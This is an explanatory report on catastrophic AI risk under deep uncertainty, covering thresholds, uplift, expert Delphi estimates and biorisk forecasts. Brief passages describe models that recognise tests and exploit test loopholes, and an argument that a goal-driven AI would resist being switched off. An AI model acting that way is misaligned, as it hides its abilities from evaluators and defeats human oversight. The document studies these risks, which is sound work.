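# Catastrophic AI Risk Under Deep Uncertainty and the Amplification of Cyber and Biological Threats

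## What catastrophic risk, deep uncertainty and dual use mean

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause, or help cause, harm on a very large scale. Legislators and researchers use the term for dangers such as AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and AI systems that escape human control. Hacking and biological weapons are older than today's AI, so much of the debate is about amplification, which means AI making an existing danger more likely or more severe. There is no agreed probability for any of these catastrophes, nor agreement on how much harm an event must cause to count as one.

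Most of the concern is with general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter, debugs a program and explains a chemistry problem. Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable of these systems. A biological design tool is a narrower AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or proposes proteins or genetic sequences. It may be very good at that even if it is useless for writing a letter.

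### Thresholds for "catastrophic"

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. It sorts risks by scope (how many people an event would affect), intensity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. Existential risks are an especially severe subset that threaten to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. A permanent worldwide tyranny might qualify even if it didn't kill everyone. The Spanish flu and the two world wars were global catastrophes by this definition, but humanity recovered from them. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe or learn from the mistake, so Bostrom and Cirkovic want people to manage such risks in advance. They add that how much worse an existential catastrophe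 would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends on how much weight the lives of possible future people deserve.

Their numbers are rough. An event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage is too small to count, and one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage is large enough. The definition is vague between those points, and they saw no need for a precise cut-off.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which participants see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Experts can hardly estimate the probability of a catastrophe without a definition of one, so the researchers gave them a five-point severity scale. Its top level covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss,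 or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

California's legislators wanted a definition of catastrophic risk that AI companies could apply to their own products. They wrote one into Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and is reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of three causes: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault,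 extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, and legislators had halved it by the time of a later Assembly analysis.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million is enough; 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough; $10 billion is not | Damage on a global scale |
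| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Civilisation-scale intangible harm also counts |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident with one of three listed causes |

In an invented case, an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, runs on a frontier model without supervision and attacks a regional electricity company's computers. The blackout kills 200 people and causes $5 billion in property damage. SB 53 covers the risk of such an event because both figures exceed its limits and its list includes unsupervised cyberattacks. The scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel places the event one level below catastrophic, at "severe", which covers up to 1 million deaths and losses of $100 million to $10 billion. The event is too small to count as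 a catastrophe under Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition.

If a criminal gang instead directed the agent at every step, the deaths and damage would be the same, but the event would seem to fall outside SB 53's definition too, because humans would be in charge, the attack would involve no weapon of the listed kinds, and the model would have obeyed its user. This makes the definition awkward to use in discussing amplification, since much of the amplification argument is about human attackers with better tools.

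The ratio of the financial threshold to the death threshold also differs: it is $1 million per death for Bostrom and Cirkovic, $100,000 per death for the Delphi scale and $20 million per death or serious injury for SB 53. These ratios are probably a by-product of round numbers, and none was meant as a price for a life. They still affect how to read the results. The Delphi panel gave most of its 24 risks at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within five years, but a loss of $100 billion with no deaths was enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in, for instance, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

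### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

A risk has a probability as well as a size, and people can be ignorant of that probability in different ways. The chance of rolling a four with a fair six-sided die is one in six, which anyone can work out from the shape of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but it can estimate the chance almost as well from records of many thousands of past fires.

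In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. He attributed the persistence of profit, which perfect competition should eliminate, to this unmeasurable uncertainty. A business that knows its odds can treat losses over many ventures as a fixed cost, like rent, but it cannot do this when nobody can measure the odds. People facing Knightian uncertainty can still list the possible outcomes. For example, a firm may know that a foreign government will grant, refuse or delay its licence, but have no probability for any of these outcomes.

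*Deep Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes for the university course CEVE 421/521, includes the objection that probabilities based on expert judgement do not really differ from "objective" ones, because every probability model rests on assumptions. Bostrom and Cirkovic also allow for risks that exist only relative to what someone knows. It can be rational to stay out of a cave that may have a lion in it, even if the cave is in fact empty and nobody has statistics on lions. So a person who lacks measured odds can still form a judgement and act on it, but problems arise when several people have to act together and their judgements differ.

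Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built that trouble into their definition of deep uncertainty. They were working at the research organisation RAND on policy decisions with effects decades ahead, and the definition survives almost unchanged in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current guide to the subject. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

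- the conceptual model that describes how the main forces in a system relate to one another;
- the probability distributions that represent uncertainty about its key variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Cyberattacks can illustrate all of them. Analysts may disagree about the model, with some expecting cheaper attack tools to lead to more damage and others expecting defenders to use the same tools to repair the weaknesses first. Two analysts who share a model may assign very different probabilities to a major attack next year. Two who agree on the probabilities may still dispute whether a tiny chance of human extinction should outweigh a near-certainty of more fraud. Disagreement alone is sufficient under the definition, so an expert who feels no doubt still faces deep uncertainty if others involved in the decision are equally sure of something else.

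The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of frontier AI, which makes the problem harder than the one Knight described. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They contrast AI with medicines. Regulators do not know in advance how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it does to a patient. Medicine needed more than a century of work on shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems to get that far. Assigning probabilities depends on this groundwork, because a probability distribution divides 100% among events that someone can describe. An analyst could add a line for "something else", but would have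 little basis for estimating its probability or cost.

Not everyone treats this as a separate category. Lempert and colleagues had already warned that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future. The CEVE 421/521 notes treat an unknown range of outcomes as part of deep uncertainty, and give AI's long-term impact on society and the economy as an example. The distinction is still useful because people can settle a disagreement over odds with better data, but data on known events may reveal nothing about an event no one has thought of.

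Asteroid impacts are at the opposite end. Craters preserve a record of past impacts, and astronomers can observe the asteroids that pass harmlessly. If the record showed an average of one impact per thousand years with no trend, Bostrom and Cirkovic reason, the chance for the coming year would be about 0.1% (which works out at a little under 10% for a century). The basic insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues start from shows what such a record is good for. Total loss up to time *t* is

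*X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)*

where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Craters help with both quantities, because they can be counted and measured. For AI catastrophes there is no series of past events from which to estimate how often they come or how large they are. AI does have a record of smaller harms, such as scams and fraud, but it is unclear how far anyone can extrapolate from those. Carpenter and colleagues warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, a habit they call the Lucretius problem.

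Bostrom and Cirkovic thought it a mistake to study only the risks with good statistics, since many of the largest risks would then go unexamined. Governments still have to decide when to act on risks that lack good statistics. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Dual use, uplift and threat models

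Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A company's security tester may run a program that lists which of its computers have out-of-date software. The company uses the list to install the missing updates, but an intruder who obtained it could use it to choose which computers to attack. Vaccine researchers study how the immune system recognises a disease so that they can protect people, but someone with hostile aims could in principle read the same publications. Defenders in both fields need this knowledge as much as attackers do, so suppressing it reduces safety in some ways and improves it in others. The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more over a stated period, and a dual-use technology may favour either side.

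Much dual-use information is already public. California's legislators therefore excluded from their definition of "catastrophic risk" any information from a model that people can also find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, general AI model). The exclusion is in effect a test of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools and knowledge make possible.

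Researchers assess marginal risk by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the best alternative, usually the internet alone. If 20 of 100 beginners repair a washing machine using the internet, and 30 of 100 similar beginners succeed when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a 50% increase in successes. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out uplift is a weaker finding than measuring it, but it can be enough to cross a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model has reached it or testers cannot rule out that it has.

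Judging how much danger uplift on a task creates requires a threat model, which is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what would stop them. For example, someone committing invoice fraud has to find out who supplies a company, write a convincing invoice, get the accounts department to pay it, and collect the money before anyone notices. A chatbot may improve the invoice a great deal, but this large uplift adds little marginal risk if the accounts department phones every supplier before paying. If bad writing was the only thing that gave fraudsters away, even a modest uplift could increase the risk a lot.

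### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system, from unreliable answers to a loss of human control. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and the examples Bengio and colleagues discuss are effects on the labour market and human autonomy.

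The choice of threshold affects which of these can count as catastrophic. SB 53 requires a single incident, so it excludes slow damage to the labour market, however large. The Delphi panel's list included inequality and unemployment, so the panel could rate them catastrophic.

The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues separate "weapons and cyberattacks", where a human uses AI as a tool, from "dangerous capabilities", which could do harm through misuse, accident or a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They accept that an AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The unsupervised agent that caused the invented blackout is just as hard to place, because it carried out a cyberattack even though nobody may have meant any harm.

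## How researchers describe a danger they cannot yet measure

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of dangers that could set civilisation back worldwide or end it, and the Department of Homeland Security turned to RAND for the work. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It is easier to tell what is missing in the case of AI when it stands beside dangers that scientists have studied for much longer. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who wrote the assessment, reviewed unclassified research on each hazard and reached these verdicts:

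| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain"; depends on human decisions about safety and use, among much else | Little experience to go on and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | A geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they happen; weaker on when, where and with what global effects |
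| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions; much less certainty about later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood | Strong for natural outbreaks; little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |

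The figures in the middle column differ a lot in quality. The asteroid figure is based on evidence from craters and telescopes, but the range for nuclear war is so wide that it mainly reflects disagreement. An AI-assisted biological attack would fall under the part of the pandemic row with little evidence.

Willis and colleagues expected readers to want a probability for every hazard, but they gave two reasons for not making probabilities central. First, the evidence was thin. Researchers sometimes make up for missing data with structured elicitation, in which they question experts by a strict procedure and combine the answers, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably fall short for risks as new as AI. Second, probabilities can make unlike dangers seem more comparable than they are. Analysts often rank such dangers on one scale by multiplying each event's probability by its consequences.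 A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. If the first estimate rests on geology and the second on guesswork, the equal scores hide the difference in evidence, which is what a planner most needs to know.

Some researchers use a storyline approach, in which they set out the chain of events from hazard to harm and mark which links people understand. For example, a severe solar storm could damage electricity grids. Engineers can shield equipment or shut it down when warned, utilities can stockpile transformers that take a long time to manufacture, and governments can store food. People can see where each of these measures would help without knowing the probability of a storm.

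For AI, the chain was too vague to be that useful. Willis and colleagues could list ways to make a catastrophe less likely, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to roll a system back. But under response and recovery they wrote "not applicable", because they knew too little about how an AI catastrophe would unfold or end.

Researchers also warn against mistaking low confidence for low probability. A mechanic who has not opened the bonnet should have little confidence in any claim about the engine, including that it is fine. Willis and colleagues judged that the risk from AI would rise over the coming decade, but could not say by how much.

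Their verdict dates from 2024 and rests on a literature review, so new evidence could overturn it. A record of near misses would help, as would a validated model of how AI-related harm spreads. But as of May 2026, according to Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), there was still little empirical evidence on which to base assessments of catastrophic AI risk. Experts therefore rely on best guesses at "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Declining to give a number also has a weakness, because a government that sets a budget for AI safety acts as if it had some view of the odds, even if nobody writes it down.

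### The evidence dilemma

Willis and colleagues described what was known at one moment, while the evidence dilemma is about timing. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so people must risk acting either too early or too late.

Measurement lags partly because AI systems change quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. A study that takes a year to design, run and publish will often describe a system that its developer has already replaced. Testing before release has also become harder. Models can more often tell a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

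Even a genuine test result can be hard to interpret. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, discusses this problem. Good answers to questions about viruses do not show that a model could help someone cause harm, just as a high score on the entrance exam for American law schools does not show that it can practise law. A low score can also understate the danger, because a model may become more dangerous once someone connects it to other software.

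The dilemma does not by itself favour acting early, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. It also assumes that serious harm could arrive before good evidence does, and that the harm would be hard to undo. If either assumption is false, a government can learn as it goes. Fraud with AI-generated voices, for example, produces many separate victims, so police and banks can adjust as cases accumulate, although Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common such harms are remains limited. A single very large event would not give them that chance. FAS therefore suggests asking of any proposal whether the relevant evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can collect it faster.

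The same reasoning helps explain why the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is narrower than the first edition, published in January 2025, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio's foreword gives two reasons for the change. Careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The choice also follows the declaration governments issued at the Bletchley summit, which drew attention to particular safety risks at the frontier while recognising wider effects on fairness and human rights.

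The "emerging" risks include some that have already caused documented harm and others that are uncertain but could be severe. The 2026 edition does not cover everything that AI does wrong, so reading it as a full survey would give a lopsided picture.

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. People who expect different futures look for different evidence, which accounts for much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk.

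### Mirage, normal technology or autonomous power

After workshops that more than 300 people attended, FAS sorted the debate into three broad views of what AI is. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

| | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The people who build, sell, buy and promote AI | People and institutions working with AI | People, and increasingly AI systems themselves |
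| Usual comparison | Cryptocurrencies and earlier AI booms | Steam power and electricity | Biological evolution and pandemics |
| Expected course | Disappointment | Gradual change over decades | Possibly drastic change within years |
| Main dangers | Fraud, wasted investment, premature deployment | Brittle systems, misplaced trust, more capable attackers | Concentrated power, loss of control, possibly extinction |

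Proponents of the mirage view start by questioning why people believe AI is powerful. People see benchmark scores and demonstrations, but developers can tune a model to a benchmark and choose which demonstrations to show. People also tend to attribute a mind to anything that writes fluently. The companies making the grandest claims need investors to believe them, and AI has been through cycles of great promises and collapsed funding. FAS borrows the term "charismatic technology" from the researcher Morgan Ames for a technology whose hold on the public imagination far exceeds what it has been shown to do. Someone who holds the mirage view can still accept that particular AI tools are useful.

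People who hold this view distrust benchmarks, so higher scores won't persuade them much. Reliable work on unfamiliar tasks in ordinary workplaces should persuade them, as should customers who pay enough to cover the full cost of the systems. The strongest version of the view, that the systems have little real ability behind their fluent language, is already difficult to defend. FAS reports that by May 2026 leading systems could write and debug software and analyse technical and scientific material, though unevenly. The more modest claim, that sellers exaggerate what a given product can do reliably, is much easier to defend, because a model may solve a hard programming problem once and then fail on a closely related one.

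Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton University, made the best-known case for the second view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In the passage that FAS quotes, they write that calling AI normal is "not to understate its impact", but they reject treating it as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". As FAS presents it, their argument relies heavily on a comparison with electricity, which transformed manufacturing only after factory owners had reorganised their factories and invested in other equipment. If AI is similar, its largest effects will depend on training, regulation and the redesign of organisations, all of which take time. Uneven performance slows adoption further, because an organisation that can't predict when a system will fail has to keep people involved.

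Evidence on adoption is mixed for the view that AI is a normal technology. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but that probably less than 10% of the population uses it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Asking a chatbot for help with a letter also counts as adoption in a sense, but it is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory around AI. Stronger evidence against the normal-technology view would be systems that take over whole jobs without supervision, with large effects on the economy within a few years.

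The normal-technology view leaves room for catastrophe. FAS lists among the dangers that people with limited skills may become able to do things that once required experts, in hacking, biology and other fields. The electricity comparison is less reassuring about attackers than about companies. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and satisfy regulators, whereas a criminal can start using a tool the day it appears. Institutional caution would not slow an attacker, though a lack of equipment or practical skill might.

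Two arguments support the autonomous-power view. One extrapolates from recent progress, especially in programming. AI companies rely heavily on software work to develop new models, so models that can do that work could speed up the development of their successors, which could then speed it up further. The other is conceptual, and FAS cites Joseph Carlsmith's paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for it. Suppose a highly capable system's goal is to make as much of some product as possible. It will make less if someone switches it off or takes away its computers, so it has a reason to prevent both, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. The same holds for almost any sufficiently ambitious goal. People who accept these premises may regard even a low probability of extinction as enough to make the problem a top priority.

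The extrapolation relies on trends that could flatten, and the conceptual argument applies only to systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods, which future AI systems may or may not do. The extrapolation would lose much of its support if AI did more and more of the research at AI companies without speeding up progress. Good behaviour by very capable systems would count against the conceptual argument, but less so if the systems could tell they were being tested.

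Some people who hold the autonomous-power view argue that waiting for direct evidence of the worst outcomes is a mistake, because the outcomes might come before the evidence. They may well be right, but this argument also makes their position hard to refute. It seems fair to ask them which intermediate signs would raise or lower their concern. At a January 2026 meeting described by FAS (2026), policymakers, including two members of Congress, discussed with outside experts what such warning signs might be.

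FAS is not entirely neutral. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Converging Risks*, has published a statement on superintelligence that FAS itself cites as an example of the autonomous-power view. On the other side, Andrew Reddie, FAS's senior adviser for the project, co-wrote *The LLM Mirage*. FAS says that the opinions in *Converging Risks* are its authors' own. *Converging Risks* describes the mirage view fairly but makes little use of it afterwards, because it analyses global risks mainly through the normal-technology and autonomous-power views.

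### Conditional threat models

A conditional threat model describes how an attack or accident could follow from an assumed development, such as AI providing expert help to people who lack training. People who disagree about whether that development will happen can still examine what would follow if it did. Similarly, an engineer can work out which streets would flood if a dam broke, and how long residents would have to leave, without knowing how likely the dam is to break.

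The logic is easy to write down:

*P(catastrophe by this route) = P(condition) × P(catastrophe, given the condition)*

The model covers only the second term on the right, so even a good one gives no information about the first. This is useful in a divided field, because a sceptic who puts the probability of the condition at 1% and an alarmed colleague who puts it at 60% can work on the same model. But the model can also mislead readers, because a detailed story is more vivid than a bare one and may feel more likely, even though each added detail can only make the story less probable.

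A pandemic exercise in February 2025 is a good example of both the use and the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, ran it with the Munich Security Conference for 14 senior figures from fields such as AI, biotechnology and public health. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) give an account of it in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. In the scenario, an extremist group in an invented country uses AI tools to engineer a virus and releases it. The participants received the story in three stages:

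| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 |

The scenario's final death toll, about 60 million, is stated to the last person, which makes it look like a finding. It came from an epidemiological model that two Deloitte employees built for the exercise. About 7% of the people infected in the scenario die. If the designers had chosen assumptions that halved that share, the toll would have been about 30 million, but the real-world risk would have been the same. The toll also depends on a well-resourced group with trained scientists existing, wanting this outcome, succeeding technically and escaping notice until it is too late.

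The figure estimates how bad the outcome could be if everything in the scenario happened, so it should not appear in a list of predicted deaths. The scenario's opening date has now passed, but it would be equally wrong to count the exercise as a failed prediction.

The exercise produced informed judgements. The participants considered the scenario plausible and wanted action in the near term, and none favoured waiting to see what happens. Several described it as the kind of event that security professionals take seriously despite an assumed low probability. They disagreed about the obstacles, and some argued that AI does little to remove the need for physical materials and hands-on skill. These opinions deserve some weight, but they come from 14 people whom the organisers invited and who had just worked through a vivid story, so they are a poor measure of what experts in general believe.

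*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later RAND exercises, with 119 participants, that used a similar scenario. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Repeating the scenario helps to separate problems that any group of officials would face from the quirks of one group, but it is no better than a single exercise at showing how likely the accident is.

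Evidence can count fairly directly against a conditional threat model. If AI systems gain the ability the model assumes and the next step does not follow, at least one link in the chain is wrong or incomplete. Sceptics can also challenge a link before then by showing that some obstacle would remain despite the new ability.

### The objection that catastrophe is a distraction

Some critics think all this effort goes to the wrong subject, an objection FAS attributes to the mirage camp. They argue that governments focused on future AI risks may neglect fraud, biased systems, exploited workers, environmental damage and public bodies buying software that doesn't work. They also argue that companies benefit from such warnings, because saying a product might endanger humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. On this reading, grand claims about superintelligence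 are largely a way to keep attracting money.

In the foreword to the NTI exercise, for example, its co-chairs Ernest Moniz and Wolfgang Ischinger write that the AI company Anthropic found its latest language model could help a person with a basic technical background to develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They praise Anthropic for recognising and addressing the risk. Bengio and colleagues report only that companies' tests in 2025 failed to rule out such help, which is a weaker claim. The stronger wording in the foreword makes the danger sound better established and the product more impressive.

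The usual reply is that a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, so it should be judged on the evidence. Many of the people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously also have no AI product to sell, including the RAND researchers who assessed it for the US government and said openly how little evidence they had.

Concerns about present harms and possible catastrophes can overlap. Bengio and colleagues include scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images among the emerging risks, and these are already hurting people. FAS identifies several measures that people with different views of AI could support, such as better testing, more openness about what models can and cannot do, and government staff who understand the systems. A regulator with such staff would be better able to catch both worthless and dangerous products.

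This reply is only partly convincing, because officials and researchers have limited time. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy and copyright when its scope narrowed, and the United Nations panel may or may not give them equal care. Finding out whether attention to catastrophe reduces overall attention to present harms would require tracking measures such as enforcement budgets and legislative time as the debate changes.

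The worry about company influence is easier to act on. FAS recommends that government agencies acquire the expertise and access to evaluate claims about AI capabilities, rather than relying entirely on the companies' assurances. This would help whether a company exaggerates the danger of its model or plays it down.

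## Estimating the risk with expert judgement and causal models

Many researchers estimate the risk of AI catastrophes even though there are no past ones to count. Some ask experts for a probability directly. Others break a catastrophe into steps, estimate each step and combine the results, but they usually need experts to estimate the steps too. Most of the estimates therefore depend on someone's judgement, and it matters who made it and what question they answered.

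### The panel of 272 experts

For their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and invited colleagues whom participants nominated. Of these 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The team also recruited through a public volunteer form and professional networks, but could not track response rates for those routes. The 272 panel members came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions.

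The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert judged only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of people rating a risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. An expert might give 5 points to "negligible", 20 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 15 to "catastrophic", where the last figure means a 15% chance of catastrophe. In later rounds the form already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged them from changing those answers.

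The headline figures are averages of the points for "catastrophic" over the five years to late 2030, under "business as usual". In that scenario, organisations and governments carry on with their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The panel also rated a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

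| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals show roughly how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how far experts as a group might be from the truth. Business as usual is also an assumption, and the panel did not estimate how likely it was. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have pictured voluntary standards and another a strict licensing system.

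Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several reasons the figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each respondent rated their own speciality. Subject experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths, while the Delphi scale's was 1 million. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap comes from who made the estimates and how much from the different thresholds.

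The panel also poorly represents opinion outside the West. Of the 211 members whose region Saeri and colleagues report, 79% were from North America or Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The supplementary analyses don't break down the estimates by region, and such a breakdown would mean little with so few people from some regions spread over 24 risks.

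### What 18 chances of one in ten add up to

Suppose that each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, so

*P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85*

Saeri and colleagues never asked the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. They therefore warn against concluding that the panel thinks a catastrophe by then is about 85% likely.

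Correlation between the catastrophes could greatly change the chance of at least one happening. If they could happen only as part of one big disaster, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. If they overlapped as little as possible, at least one would be nearly certain, because 18 chances of at least 10% add up to at least 180%. The averages are therefore compatible with anything from about one in five to near-certainty, and 85% is no better supported than other figures in that range.

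The categories seem to overlap a good deal. An AI-assisted biological attack fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues accept. Other categories look more like causes than separate disasters. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states that race one another and release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" covers rules that do not keep up. If a rushed release led to a devastating cyberattack, an expert could reasonably count it under both of these as well as "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether the categories are meant to overlap. In their main text, they say that each risk was assigned to the most relevant category without treating the categories as mutually exclusive, but in their supplement they say that the designers of the system meant the categories to be mutually exclusive.

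The experts' comments also raise doubts about what they were estimating. One who rated false information cited the money people already lose to scams and doubted that anyone could keep the total below $100 billion over five years. This expert was adding up a very large number of ordinary frauds. Another, who rated unequal performance across groups, asked whether to count all the harm or only the marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Two experts who agreed on every fact could still give very different percentages if they answered that question differently.

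The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

Much of this is lost when the figures reach the public. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that AI acquires dangerous weapons abilities or does enough harm to kill millions of people. The article gives the full definition further down, including the $100 billion alternative, but many readers will remember the deaths. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but it is not an estimate of the chance that an attack kills a million people.

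### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Estimates for a narrower question are much smaller. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. They also asked how that risk would change if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gained particular abilities.

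The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave these annual probabilities:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
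| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus in a laboratory | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 7%. Both are well below the Delphi panel's 21%, even though 100,000 deaths is a lower threshold than a million. The Delphi category also includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and purely financial losses, so the two groups may disagree less than it appears.

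The first two rows allow a rough check. Call the epidemic *E* and the success on the virology test *C*. A consistent forecaster's baseline has to be a weighted average of the two possibilities:

*P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)*

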